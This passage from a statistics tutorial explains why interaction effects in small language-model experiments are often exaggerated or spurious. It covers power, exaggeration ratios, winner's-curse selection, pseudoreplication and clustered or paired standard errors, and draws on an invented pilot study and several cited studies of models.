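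### One significant effect and one non-significant effect

Researchers often compare two p-values instead of testing the interaction. If pushback has a significant effect under prompt B but not under prompt A, they conclude that the prompt changes the effect. This doesn't follow, because the difference between the two estimates may itself be far from significant.

If the invented experiment had found an effect of 22 points under prompt B and 14 under prompt A, each with a standard error of about 9.3 points, the p-values would be about 0.02 and 0.13. The difference between the two effects would be 8 points with a standard error of 13.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.54. These results would be compatible with pushback having the same effect under both prompts.

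Comparing p-values often produces a false interaction, even in ordinary data. Suppose that pushback has the same true effect under both prompts and that each test has 50 per cent power. The probability that only the first test is significant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that only the second is significant is the same. A researcher who compares p-values will therefore find a false interaction half the time, whereas a direct test of the interaction would produce one only about 5 per cent of the time. Raising the power of each test to 80 per cent reduces the false-interaction rate from comparing p-values only to 32 per cent.

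The problem grows with the number of models. If five models have the same true effect and a researcher tests each one independently with 50 per cent power, the chance that all five tests agree is 1 in 16. Otherwise, the researcher could report that some models respond to pushback and others do not.

The follow-up by Aamir and Bin Adil contains a real example of this pattern. The simple objection led the emotional one by 37 questions to 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (p-value about 0.002) and by 35 to 30 in Llama-3.2-1B (p-value about 0.5). Comparing the two models directly, with their results treated as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence that the models still respond differently is therefore much weaker than the two separate tests suggest.

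Simonsohn speculates that this fallacy is the second most common reason so many small studies appear to find interactions, the first being that researchers try several analyses until one is significant. The fallacy can also hide a real interaction. Effects of 30 and 60 points could both be significant, and a researcher who looked only at the two p-values would conclude that the prompt made no difference to the effect.

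### Replication rates for interactions and main effects

Replications in psychology fit the prediction that interactions are less reliable. Schweizer and Köppel cite Altmejd and colleagues' analysis of 131 replication attempts, in which 8 of the 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects.

Of the 41 interactions, 37 came from the Reproducibility Project in Psychology, in which teams repeated 100 published studies, so the count above and the project's own count rest mostly on the same evidence. In the project's count, 8 of 37 interactions (22 per cent) replicated, compared with 23 of 49 main or simple effects (47 per cent). A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of another. The difference is 25 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 45, so it is fairly clear that interactions replicated less often, but not how much less often.

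The replications had an average power of 92 per cent to detect effects as large as those originally reported. The failures therefore probably occurred more because many of the original estimates were too large or reflected no real effect than because the replications were too small. The type of effect may not be the whole explanation, however, because the comparison of interactions with other effects doesn't adjust for differences between fields. Results from social psychology replicated half as often as those from cognitive psychology, where researchers more often measure the same people in several conditions.

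Another cause, Schweizer and Köppel suggest, is that researchers test many interactions without a strong reason to expect them. They calculate the chance that a significant effect is real as power × R / (power × R + 0.05), where R is the odds, before the study is run, that the effect exists. If R is 0.25, or one real effect for every four that don't exist, 80 per cent of significant results are real at 80 per cent power, but only a third are at the 10 per cent power in Gelman's example. If the interactions researchers test are also less plausible than the main effects, that share is lower still.

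Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found a similar gap in an earlier generation of language models. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, they gave the materials from 156 published experiments to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and generated one response for every original participant. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions were significant in the same direction as in the human data. GPT-4 had the lowest rate for both, based on 454 main effects but only 81 interactions.

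This is only indirect evidence about pilots, because Cui and colleagues tested whether a model reproduces a result found in people, not whether a second experiment on the same model reproduces the first. An interaction could fail their test because the human result was wrong or because the model behaves differently from people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that even when model responses match the direction of human results, it is uncertain whether the same statistical analysis would support the same conclusions.

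Statistical significance is also a weak test for these models because their responses varied less than people's and differed more between conditions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this tendency to overestimate effects as a general problem with such simulations. When the original study found no significant interaction, the models still produced a significant one in 52 to 80 per cent of cases. The direction of the effects is more informative because it doesn't depend on a significance threshold. GPT-4 matched the human direction for 80 per cent of main effects but only 62 per cent of interactions, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

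## How selecting striking pilot results exaggerates them

In the invented pilot, the interaction has a standard error of 13.2 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 26 points from zero. If the true interaction is 10 points, a significant estimate must overstate its size by a factor of at least 2.6. A team that acts only on significant results will therefore act on an estimate that is far too large, even if it ran the experiment and the test correctly.

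### A thousand pilots with the same true interaction

If 1,000 teams ran this pilot, each with new questions, their estimates would scatter around the true value of 10 points, with about two-thirds falling between −3 and 23. The average of all 1,000 would be about 10, because the method is unbiased.

About 882 of the estimates aren't significant, and these average 7 points. Of the 118 significant ones, about 115 are above 26 points and 3 are below −26. The 118 have an average size of 32 points, more than three times the true interaction, and this bias comes entirely from setting the other 882 aside.

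About half of the significant estimates are between 26 and 31 points in size, so the pilot's estimate of 30 is typical of the significant results that a true interaction of 10 produces. A larger true interaction could also produce an estimate of 30, so the pilot doesn't prove that the true interaction is 10.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The sign error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. Here the exaggeration ratio is about 3.2 and the sign error rate is about 3 per cent.

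Both depend only on λ, the true effect divided by its standard error. If the estimates follow a normal curve, with Φ(x) the share of the standard curve below x and φ(x) its height at x, then:

- power = Φ(λ − 1.96) + Φ(−λ − 1.96)
- sign error rate = Φ(−λ − 1.96) / power
- exaggeration ratio = [φ(λ − 1.96) + φ(λ + 1.96) + λ(Φ(λ − 1.96) − Φ(−λ − 1.96))] / (λ × power)

The table applies these formulas to the invented pilot.

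| True interaction | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 31 points | 6.3 | 15% |
| 10 points | 12% | 32 points | 3.2 | 3% |
| 15 points | 21% | 33 points | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 20 points | 33% | 35 points | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| 30 points | 62% | 38 points | 1.3 | below 0.1% |
| 40 points | 86% | 44 points | 1.1 | below 0.1% |

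When the true interaction rises from 5 to 30 points, the average significant estimate rises only from 31 to 38. Readers can therefore infer little about the size of the true interaction from the size of a significant estimate in this pilot.

The exaggeration is small in a study with high power. Gelman and Carlin give an exaggeration ratio of 1.12 at 80 per cent power, and find that exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50 per cent power and sign errors below about 10 per cent. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) points out that below 50 per cent power, every significant estimate is larger than the true effect. The invented pilot has less than 50 per cent power to detect any true interaction smaller than 26 points.

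Medical research has the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power of the clinical trials it examined was 13 per cent. When a trial with that power reaches significance, it overestimates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average, which is close to the table's figure for a true interaction of 10 points.

The calculation is unfamiliar even to specialists. Gelman once set statistics doctoral students an exam question on the case behind his 16-times rule, asking how often a study would find the interaction and how much the significant estimates would exaggerate it. No student got any part right. By the formulas above, the significant estimates would average 3.5 times the true size, and about 4 per cent would have the wrong sign.

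### Choosing a plausible true effect

These calculations require an assumption about the true effect, and the pilot's own estimate is a poor choice because selection may already have inflated it. If the true interaction is assumed to be 30 points, the pilot has 62 per cent power and an exaggeration ratio of only 1.3, which makes the result look much more reliable than it may be. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumption on evidence from outside the study.

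Their main example is a study of 2,972 Americans, which found that 56 per cent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48 per cent for other parents. The 8-point difference had a p-value of 0.015 and a standard error of about 3.3 points. But earlier research on births had found that factors such as race, parental age and birth order change the proportion of girls by at most about 2 points, and usually by less.

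If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant estimate would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19 per cent of the time. If the true difference were 0.3 points, the estimate would be 25 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time. The sample was large by the standards of psychology, but far too small to measure such a small effect reliably.

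Researchers studying language models rarely have such a long record of earlier measurements, but they can use interactions from similar experiments and calculate the exaggeration ratio for a range of possible true effects.

### The probability that a significant interaction is real

So far we have assumed that the true interaction is small but real. Some of the interactions that researchers test don't exist, and about 5 per cent of the tests of those will give a significant result by chance. Schweizer and Köppel's formula for the share of significant results that are real accounts for these false positives. A count of hypothetical pilots shows how the formula works.

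Suppose researchers test 1,000 interactions in pilots like this one. Assume, optimistically, that half of them are real, each with a true size of 10 points. With 12 per cent power, about 59 of the 500 real interactions will be significant, and so will 25 of the 500 that aren't real. So about 70 per cent of the significant interactions, 59 / (59 + 25), will be real.

Suppose a sceptic is right that only one in ten of the interactions tested in pilot studies is real. Among 1,000 tested, about 12 of the 100 real interactions will be significant, along with 45 of the other 900, so only 21 per cent of the significant results will be real.

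| Proportion of tested interactions that are real | True size 10 points (12% power) | True size 30 points (62% power) |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 70% | 93% |
| One in ten | 21% | 58% |

At 12 per cent power, a significant interaction is more likely to be real than a false positive only if at least 30 per cent of the interactions tested are real. John Ioannidis made a well-known version of this argument in 2005, when he showed that a significant result is more likely to be false than true if power is low and the hypothesis is only modestly plausible (cited in Tanboga, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*).

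The formula treats all significant results alike, whether they barely pass or have tiny p-values. A researcher who knows the estimate can do better by comparing how likely that estimate is under each hypothesis. An estimate of 30 points is about 4.2 times as likely if the true interaction is 10 points as if there is none. This raises the optimist's probability to 81 per cent and the sceptic's to 32 per cent. Even the hypothesis that fits best, a true interaction of exactly 30 points, makes the estimate only 13 times as likely as no interaction does, which raises the sceptic's probability to 59 per cent.

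The starting proportion, called the prior, is a judgement that the pilot can't supply. The optimist could argue that a system prompt stressing politeness would make a model more sensitive to objections. The sceptic could point to how few interactions replicated in Altmejd and colleagues' analysis. Both should choose their priors before seeing the result, because a striking pattern makes almost any explanation seem plausible.

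A prior can also correct the estimate itself, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose true interactions of this kind follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. The best estimate is the observed one multiplied by τ² / (τ² + 13.2²). A sceptic who sets τ at 10 points would reduce the 30-point estimate to 11, while an optimist who sets it at 20 would reduce it to 21.

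*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that shrinkage with a badly chosen prior can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse. For example, a researcher who expected an interaction of 40 points, give or take 10, would raise the pilot's estimate from 30 to 36.

### Selection without a significance test

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he wouldn't normally use the exaggeration ratio and sign error rate in his own work, because both rely on statistical significance, which he considers a bad way to summarise data. Abandoning significance tests would not remove the bias, because it appears whenever researchers look at several noisy estimates and follow up the most striking one.

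Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, report that when independent estimates have the same true value, the highest of four averages 1.03 standard errors above that value, and the highest of 16 averages 1.77. If a team measured 16 separate interactions with the invented pilot's precision, the highest estimate would average 33 points if every true value were 10, and 23 points if every true value were zero. Corrections for multiple tests reduce the false positives this produces, but they don't shrink the selected estimate.

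Hu and Tang studied selection in systems designed to improve themselves. In each round of their main experiments, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions. The system scored them on a small set of questions and adopted the best version if it scored higher than the current instructions. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection.

In a preregistered study with eight runs per setting, systems that used 16 questions for selection had selection scores 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The same problem affected GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. With 16 questions, it appeared to raise accuracy at classifying banking queries by 18.8 points, but the real gain was about 1.2 points.

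These gaps are larger than one round of selection would produce, because the systems reused the same questions for up to 20 rounds. Choosing the best of a few pilot results is more like the first round alone. In that round, with 16 questions, the measured gains from the changes the systems adopted exceeded the real gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by Hu and Tang's statistical model. Hu and Tang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the model's predictions were off by several points in individual settings.

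One of the study's pilot results also failed to replicate. In three exploratory runs on the banking task, selection with 16 questions seemed to make the model worse. The effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but the researchers found it interesting enough to preregister as a hypothesis. In the eight new runs, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and half of the runs showed no loss. The researchers had also changed which questions the model saw while rewriting its instructions, so chance may not be the only explanation.

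Leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores, select the highest result in the same way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the scores of 173 models on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After adjusting for the samples' smaller size, they estimated that the two joint leaders' score of 79.2 per cent was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

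Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check their method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The inflation on SWE-bench Verified is small because each score is fairly precise. A score of 79.2 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 13.2 points for the interaction in the invented pilot. Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good candidates introduces a bias proportional to the standard error, so the same kind of selection exaggerates small-sample interactions much more than leaderboard scores.

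### Power in research on language models

Low power was already common before the current generation of models. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined claims that a new model had beaten the previous best on GLUE, then a widely used collection of language tests. To estimate each comparison's power, they used the other published comparisons to predict the size of the improvement and how often the two models would agree. Only 46 per cent of the reported improvements had adequate power by this estimate.

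The smallest test sets had the least power. On one with 1,725 questions, a new model would have needed to beat the best existing score by about 1.6 points for the comparison to have 80 per cent power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. Most of the papers reported no significance test for these results. The figures describe models and benchmarks that researchers have long since replaced. They also concern differences between two models, and an interaction of the same size would have been harder to detect.

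More recently, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), which examines asking a model the same question several times, simulated studies that count the brands a model recommends under two conditions, using one model and one prompt. It measured effect size with Cliff's δ, the probability that a response from one condition has a higher count than a response from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower one. A value of 0.474 or more is conventionally considered large.

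With five responses per condition, the power to detect a true δ of 0.474 was between 0.15 and 0.19 with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, and between 0.17 and 0.23 with a t-test. Reaching 80 per cent power took 15 to 25 responses per condition. If no two counts are equal, two groups of five responses can differ significantly on the Mann-Whitney test only if the observed δ is at least 0.84. A true δ of 0.474 can therefore reach significance only in samples that exaggerate it by a factor of at least 1.8.

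These figures come from simulations and don't measure the power of published studies. Several brand studies by the same research group used five repetitions, but they asked many questions, and combining questions can greatly increase power. When Żatuchin simulated eight prompts and three models together, five repetitions gave 97 per cent power even for a medium effect. That simulation assumed the same true effect for every prompt and model, which is what a researcher looking for an interaction wants to test. The corrected version of the paper withdraws results from the first version that were based on synthetic data, and its power figures for a single prompt come from a new simulation. A company affiliated with the author sells a product that uses the method.

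### A published interaction with a p-value of 0.046

These calculations can be applied to a real result. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a command-line tool, but set the tool to fail every time. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, the system sent the model a message. The experiment measured the total number of times the model tried the tool.

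Four of the messages formed a 2×2 design. The content was either technical, suggesting possible causes of the fault, or "relational", telling the model that it wasn't to blame for the failure and could stop. The register was either impersonal, like a system notice, or first-person. Each of 50 tasks appeared once in every cell.

| | Impersonal | First-person | Effect of first person |
|---|---|---|---|
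| Technical | 33.4 attempts | 32.7 attempts | −0.7 |
| Relational | 31.0 attempts | 26.7 attempts | −4.2 |

The interaction is about −3.5 attempts, with a p-value of 0.046. Santana and Vico concluded that the message has its full effect only when it combines relational content with the first person. Before the experiment, they had listed this as one of four possible outcomes, so they didn't simply pick it from a large set of patterns.

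The paper doesn't report a standard error. If the p-value came from an ordinary test of the mean, the standard error would be about 1.8 attempts. This is only an approximation, because the paper used a signed-rank test, which depends on the ranks of the differences. The standard deviations in the four cells would give a standard error of 2.4 if the tasks were independent across cells. Using the same tasks in every cell probably reduced the standard error, but by an uncertain amount. The next table uses the more favourable figure of 1.8.

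| True reduction due to the interaction | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 9% | 4.3 attempts | 4.3 | 7% |
| 2 attempts | 20% | 4.5 attempts | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 3.5 attempts | 51% | 4.9 attempts | 1.4 | below 0.1% |
| 5 attempts | 81% | 5.6 attempts | 1.1 | below 0.1% |

If the interaction really reduces the number of attempts by 5, this was a well-powered study and its estimate happened to be low. If the true reduction is 1 or 2 attempts, the study could have found a significant interaction only by exaggerating it. With a standard error of 2.4, the study would have only 13 per cent power to detect a true reduction of 2 attempts, and the exaggeration ratio would be about 2.9.

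The observed result is compatible with a wide range of true reductions, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from almost no reduction to 7 attempts. Compared with no interaction, a true reduction of 3.5 attempts makes the result about seven times as likely, and a true reduction of 1 attempt makes it less than three times as likely. Using the 3.5-attempt figure, someone who had given the interaction an even chance of being real would now put the probability at 88 per cent, and someone who had given it one chance in ten would put it at 45 per cent.

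The model gave up in 36 per cent of episodes after the relational first-person message and in 8 to 14 per cent after the other three. This interaction of 18 points in the expected direction provides some support, but its p-value was 0.107. It also isn't independent confirmation, because a model that gives up early makes fewer attempts. The evidence is much stronger for the main effect of relational content, which was about 4.2 fewer attempts (p = 0.0003).

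A larger sample of tasks would narrow the interval but would not rule out another explanation. Each cell used a single message. The relational first-person message told the model "You can stop if you want", while the impersonal version said only that the option to stop was available. Santana and Vico acknowledge that the more direct permission could account for some of the difference.

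## What counts as an independent observation

The invented pilot's standard error of 13.2 points is based on 50 independent items per cell, with one sample each. Suppose the researcher had instead written 10 questions per cell and sampled each one five times. Each cell would still have 50 responses and could show the same rates, but the true standard error would be much larger, because five answers to one question tend to agree. In the extreme case, where a model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, 1,000 responses to 20 prompts give no more information about other prompts than one response to each would.

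Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from a 1984 paper by Stuart Hurlbert. The mistake is easy to make with language models because drawing another sample takes almost no effort, while someone has to write and check each new question.

### Variation between items and within items

Each item has its own probability of producing the behaviour, which is the rate the researcher would find after sampling it endlessly. Let σ_b² be the variance of these probabilities between items, and σ_w² the average variance of a single sample within an item. With I items and K samples of each, the variance of the mean is:

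Var(mean) = σ_b² / I + σ_w² / (I × K)

K appears only in the second term, so raising it brings the variance down towards σ_b²/I, and only more items can reduce it further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Even a model that never changes its answers has data noise. In Wang's example, model A is right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and model B on 52. Each count has a standard deviation of about 5, so a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

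Miller works through a case in which the items' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. Taking two samples per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. Taking more samples can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

We can also write this result in terms of r = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), the correlation between two samples of the same item. With m samples per item, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for the same number of independent responses. This multiplier is called the design effect, and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. The table shows the effective sample size for 20 items sampled 50 times each.

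| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 45.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 |

However many samples the researcher takes, the effective sample size can't exceed I/r, which is 40 for 20 items with a correlation of 0.5.

### The pilot with 10 items per cell

If r is 0.5 in the invented pilot, five samples per item give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The effective sample size falls from 50 to about 17 per cell, and the standard error of the interaction rises by a factor of √3, from 13.2 to 22.9 points. The estimate of 30 points now has a z-score of 1.3 and a p-value of 0.19, and its confidence interval runs from −15 to 75 points.

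A researcher who overlooked the repetition would calculate a standard error of 13.2 points and call any estimate beyond 26 points significant. If there were no interaction, estimates that large would occur in 26 per cent of such pilots instead of 5 per cent. The effect of the repetition depends on r, which the researcher can estimate from the pilot's repeated samples of each item. If r were 0.1, the effective sample size would be 36 per cell.

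### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same request, as it did when Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs, so σ_w² is close to zero and r is close to 1. Five greedy samples of each of 10 items would therefore count as about 10 observations. The answers can vary more on some systems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine points between greedy runs. Averaging over such runs removes some of that noise but doesn't replace new questions.

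Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding sets the temperature to zero. In a true-or-false test, this turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single greedy answer would then be as noisy as a single random one, and repeating the question could no longer reduce the noise.

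Greedy decoding can also change what the experiment measures. If the model's probability of giving way on an item rises from 45 to 55 per cent, its greedy response could switch from never giving way to always doing so, while a rise from 5 to 45 per cent might not change the result at all. An interaction measured with greedy decoding can therefore differ from the interaction in the underlying probabilities.

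### The same items in all four cells

Researchers often put the same items through every condition. In the invented pilot, each item would then have its own difference of differences. Taking that difference cancels any tendency of an item to make the model change its answer more often in every cell. It also cancels the item's general sensitivity to pushback or to the choice of prompt.

Variation in the items' own interactions does not cancel. Prompt B might make the model much more pliable about geography than about arithmetic, so the average interaction would depend on which questions the researcher happened to choose. If τ is the standard deviation of the items' true interactions, the variance of the estimated average is:

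Var(interaction) = τ² / I + 4σ_w² / (I × K)

The formula includes a 4 because each item's interaction combines four separately sampled rates. The table shows the formula's results for 10 items that appear in all four cells, again with r = 0.5 within each cell.

| Standard deviation of items' own interactions (τ) | Standard error, 5 samples per cell | z-score of a 30-point estimate | Standard error, 50 samples per cell |
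|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.4 points | 3.2 | 3.0 points |
| 15 points | 10.5 points | 2.9 | 5.6 points |
| 30 points | 13.3 points | 2.3 | 9.9 points |
| 66 points | 22.9 points | 1.3 | 21.1 points |

In the last row, an item's rate in one cell is unrelated to its rates in the others, so reusing the items brings no benefit. Treating all 200 responses as independent would give 13.2 points in every row. That figure is too large when the items behave alike and too small when they don't, so ignoring the items can hide a real interaction or produce a false one.

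Repeated sampling can help much more once differences between items cancel. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, with both models in each pair answering the same questions, and found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models needed to differ by about 11 points for significance when Wang ignored the pairing and used one answer per problem. Pairing the answers and averaging over repeated samples reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

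But these comparisons concern differences between models, not interactions between two features of a prompt, so they don't show that τ is small in an experiment like the invented one. A researcher deciding how to divide a budget between items and samples would need to estimate τ from a pilot.

### Calculating the standard error

The simplest correct analysis of the crossed pilot uses 10 numbers, one difference of differences per item. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √10, and it includes both variation between the items' interactions and sampling noise. This extends Miller's advice to compare two models by subtracting their scores question by question and analysing the differences. With 10 items, the estimate must be 2.26 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96, because the standard error is uncertain. The 30-point estimate in the third row of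 the table would just miss this threshold.

When each cell has its own items, the researcher can use clustered standard errors. For a simple mean, the researcher adds up the deviations from the mean within each item, squares each item's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides it by the number of responses. If the responses to an item are similar, their deviations add up to a large total. If they are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. For the interaction, the researcher calculates a clustered standard error for each cell and combines the four as before.

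Clusters can also be larger than one item. In MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems, each given in ten languages, the translations of a problem are not independent. Miller found that clustering by problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so 2,500 answers gave an estimate about as precise as 700 independent ones would. On DROP, which asks about 16 questions on each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger.

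A third method is the bootstrap, which estimates the standard error by drawing new samples from the data. It must draw whole items with all their responses, because drawing responses individually would again treat them as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on several paraphrases of each question, therefore resamples questions instead of individual paraphrases.

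Mixed models estimate the variation between items as part of the analysis. They combine fixed effects, such as the average effect of pushback, with random effects, which describe how items vary around that average. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that this approach gives the same results as Miller's paired and clustered formulas for two language models, and extends it to any number of them.

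A mixed model whose only random effect is the items' baseline rate assumes that every item has the same interaction. In the third row of the table, it would give a standard error of roughly 10 points instead of 13. Letting the effects of the prompt and pushback, and their interaction, also vary between items avoids this. With only 10 items, a model that complex may fail to fit, so the analysis of 10 differences is safer.

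### Clark's argument and the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers treat the particular words or sentences in an experiment as if they were the whole language. Suppose that people read 20 chosen nouns faster than 20 chosen verbs. Testing more people would measure the difference between those 40 words more precisely, but it wouldn't show that people read nouns faster in general. Drawing more samples from a language model on the same prompts has the same limitation. Psychologists and linguists now commonly address this problem by using mixed models with random effects for both words and people.

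Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied this argument to GSM-Symbolic, a study of mathematical reasoning by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Mirzadeh's team generated 50 variants of each of 100 school maths questions by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals, which the team took as evidence of limits in the models' reasoning. The data set has 5,000 variants, but they come from only 100 questions.

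The re-analysis ran 20 of the models again and fitted a mixed model in which each question had its own difficulty. It then calculated intervals by resampling the 100 questions 2,000 times, keeping each question together with its variants. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change at the 0.05 level. After Holm's correction for 20 tests, only phi-2's change remained significant. Its accuracy was 60.0 per cent on the originals and 39.7 per cent on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's accuracy fell from 87.0 to 79.4 per cent, with a p-value of 0.013 before correction and 0.25 after.

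The published figures also allow a rough estimate of r. Across the 50 versions of the 100-question set, phi-2's accuracy varied by about 3.4 points, if the reported spread is a standard deviation. It would have varied by 4.9 points if phi-2's results on variants of the same question had been no more alike than its results on variants of different questions. This implies that r was about 0.5, the value assumed for the invented pilot, and that the 5,000 answers carried about as much information as 190 independent ones.

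A non-significant result here doesn't mean that a model did equally well on the variants. For gemma-2-27b-it, the interval for the change in the odds of a correct answer runs from an 86 per cent fall to an 81 per cent rise. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to score higher or lower, 19 or more of them would score lower only about once in 50,000 times.

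But the models were not independent. Nine of the 20 were Gemma models, the rest came from three other families, and all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were unusually easy, every model would appear to do worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and after they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Their accuracy figures also differ from the original study's by up to 27 points for a single model, perhaps because that study didn't record exact model versions, so the two studies differ in more than their statistical methods.

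### Wordings and judges

Results can also vary with the wording of the pushback and the judge model, so a researcher who wants a result that holds for other wordings or judges has to count those as well as items. Messing adds a term for each to the variance formula. The variance between wordings is divided by the number of wordings, and the variance between judges by the number of judges. Neither term shrinks as the number of items grows. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about judges and works out its consequences for sample size.

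Messing examined how much each source contributed to the variance in safety ratings that three judge models gave to 141 responses. Differences between the judges, including disagreements that depended on the response or the wording, accounted for 73 per cent of the variance of the average rating. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 21 per cent, and repeated ratings for less than half a per cent. In a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72 per cent of the variance, and all the prompt-wording terms together for less than 3 per cent.

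The figure for judges depends on how widely the researcher wants to generalise. Messing's intervals allow for judges outside the panel, and are too wide if only those three matter. An interaction is less sensitive to judges than an average rating, because a judge that is equally strict in all four cells doesn't change the difference of differences. But a judge can distort the interaction if it treats one cell differently, for example by counting prompt B's apologetic style as giving way whenever the user has objected. With a single judge, the researcher can't separate that error from a real interaction, however many items there are.

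The invented pilot also uses only one wording of the pushback, so it can't measure how much the interaction varies between wordings. In Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up study, one apparent difference between objections disappeared when they used five wordings of each.

### Conversations and interacting copies

Responses within one conversation are not independent, because the model's later replies depend on its earlier ones. If a user objects three times in the same conversation, the model's three replies count as one independent observation. The same applies when several copies of a model talk to each other, as in simulations of committees or social networks.

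Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested the effect of such conversations. Each run used eight copies of a Qwen model whose instructions differed only in their private briefs. Half of the copies received briefs with one view of a budget problem, and the other half received briefs with another. In one condition the copies discussed the budget for 30 rounds, while in another they received the briefs but never interacted. Before and after, every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The outcome was each copy's total change in scores across five traits, and this total could range from 0 to 20.

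In the first of two budget scenarios, the average change was 1.68 points with discussion and 0.76 without it. The difference was almost the same in the second scenario. Treating each copy as an observation gave a p-value below 0.0000001 for the first scenario. Treating each run as one observation, with eight runs against five, gave 0.0008, the smallest possible with so few runs. The choice affected the conclusion when the researchers compared copies that had both briefs and discussion with copies that had neither. In the second scenario, the p-value for that comparison was 0.002 when they counted copies and 0.055 when they counted runs.

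This is strong evidence that the 30 rounds changed the copies' responses, but weaker evidence that talking to others was the cause. Copies that spent the same number of steps reasoning alone changed by 1.45 points in the first scenario, and the difference between discussion and solitary reasoning was not significant in either scenario.

The results also don't show that discussion made the copies in a run more alike on this measure. The highest correlation, 0.13, occurred in a condition without discussion, where it reduced 40 copies to an effective sample of 21. The estimates in the two conditions with discussion were −0.08 and 0.03. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few runs. The case for counting runs instead of copies rests mainly on the design, because copies that talk to each other can influence each other's responses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting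 population is one replicate, however many copies it contains.

Separate runs can duplicate one another. The researchers also collected budget allocations at temperature zero for runs with neither briefs nor discussion. All three runs gave identical responses, so they provided only one independent observation of that outcome.

### Several models from one family

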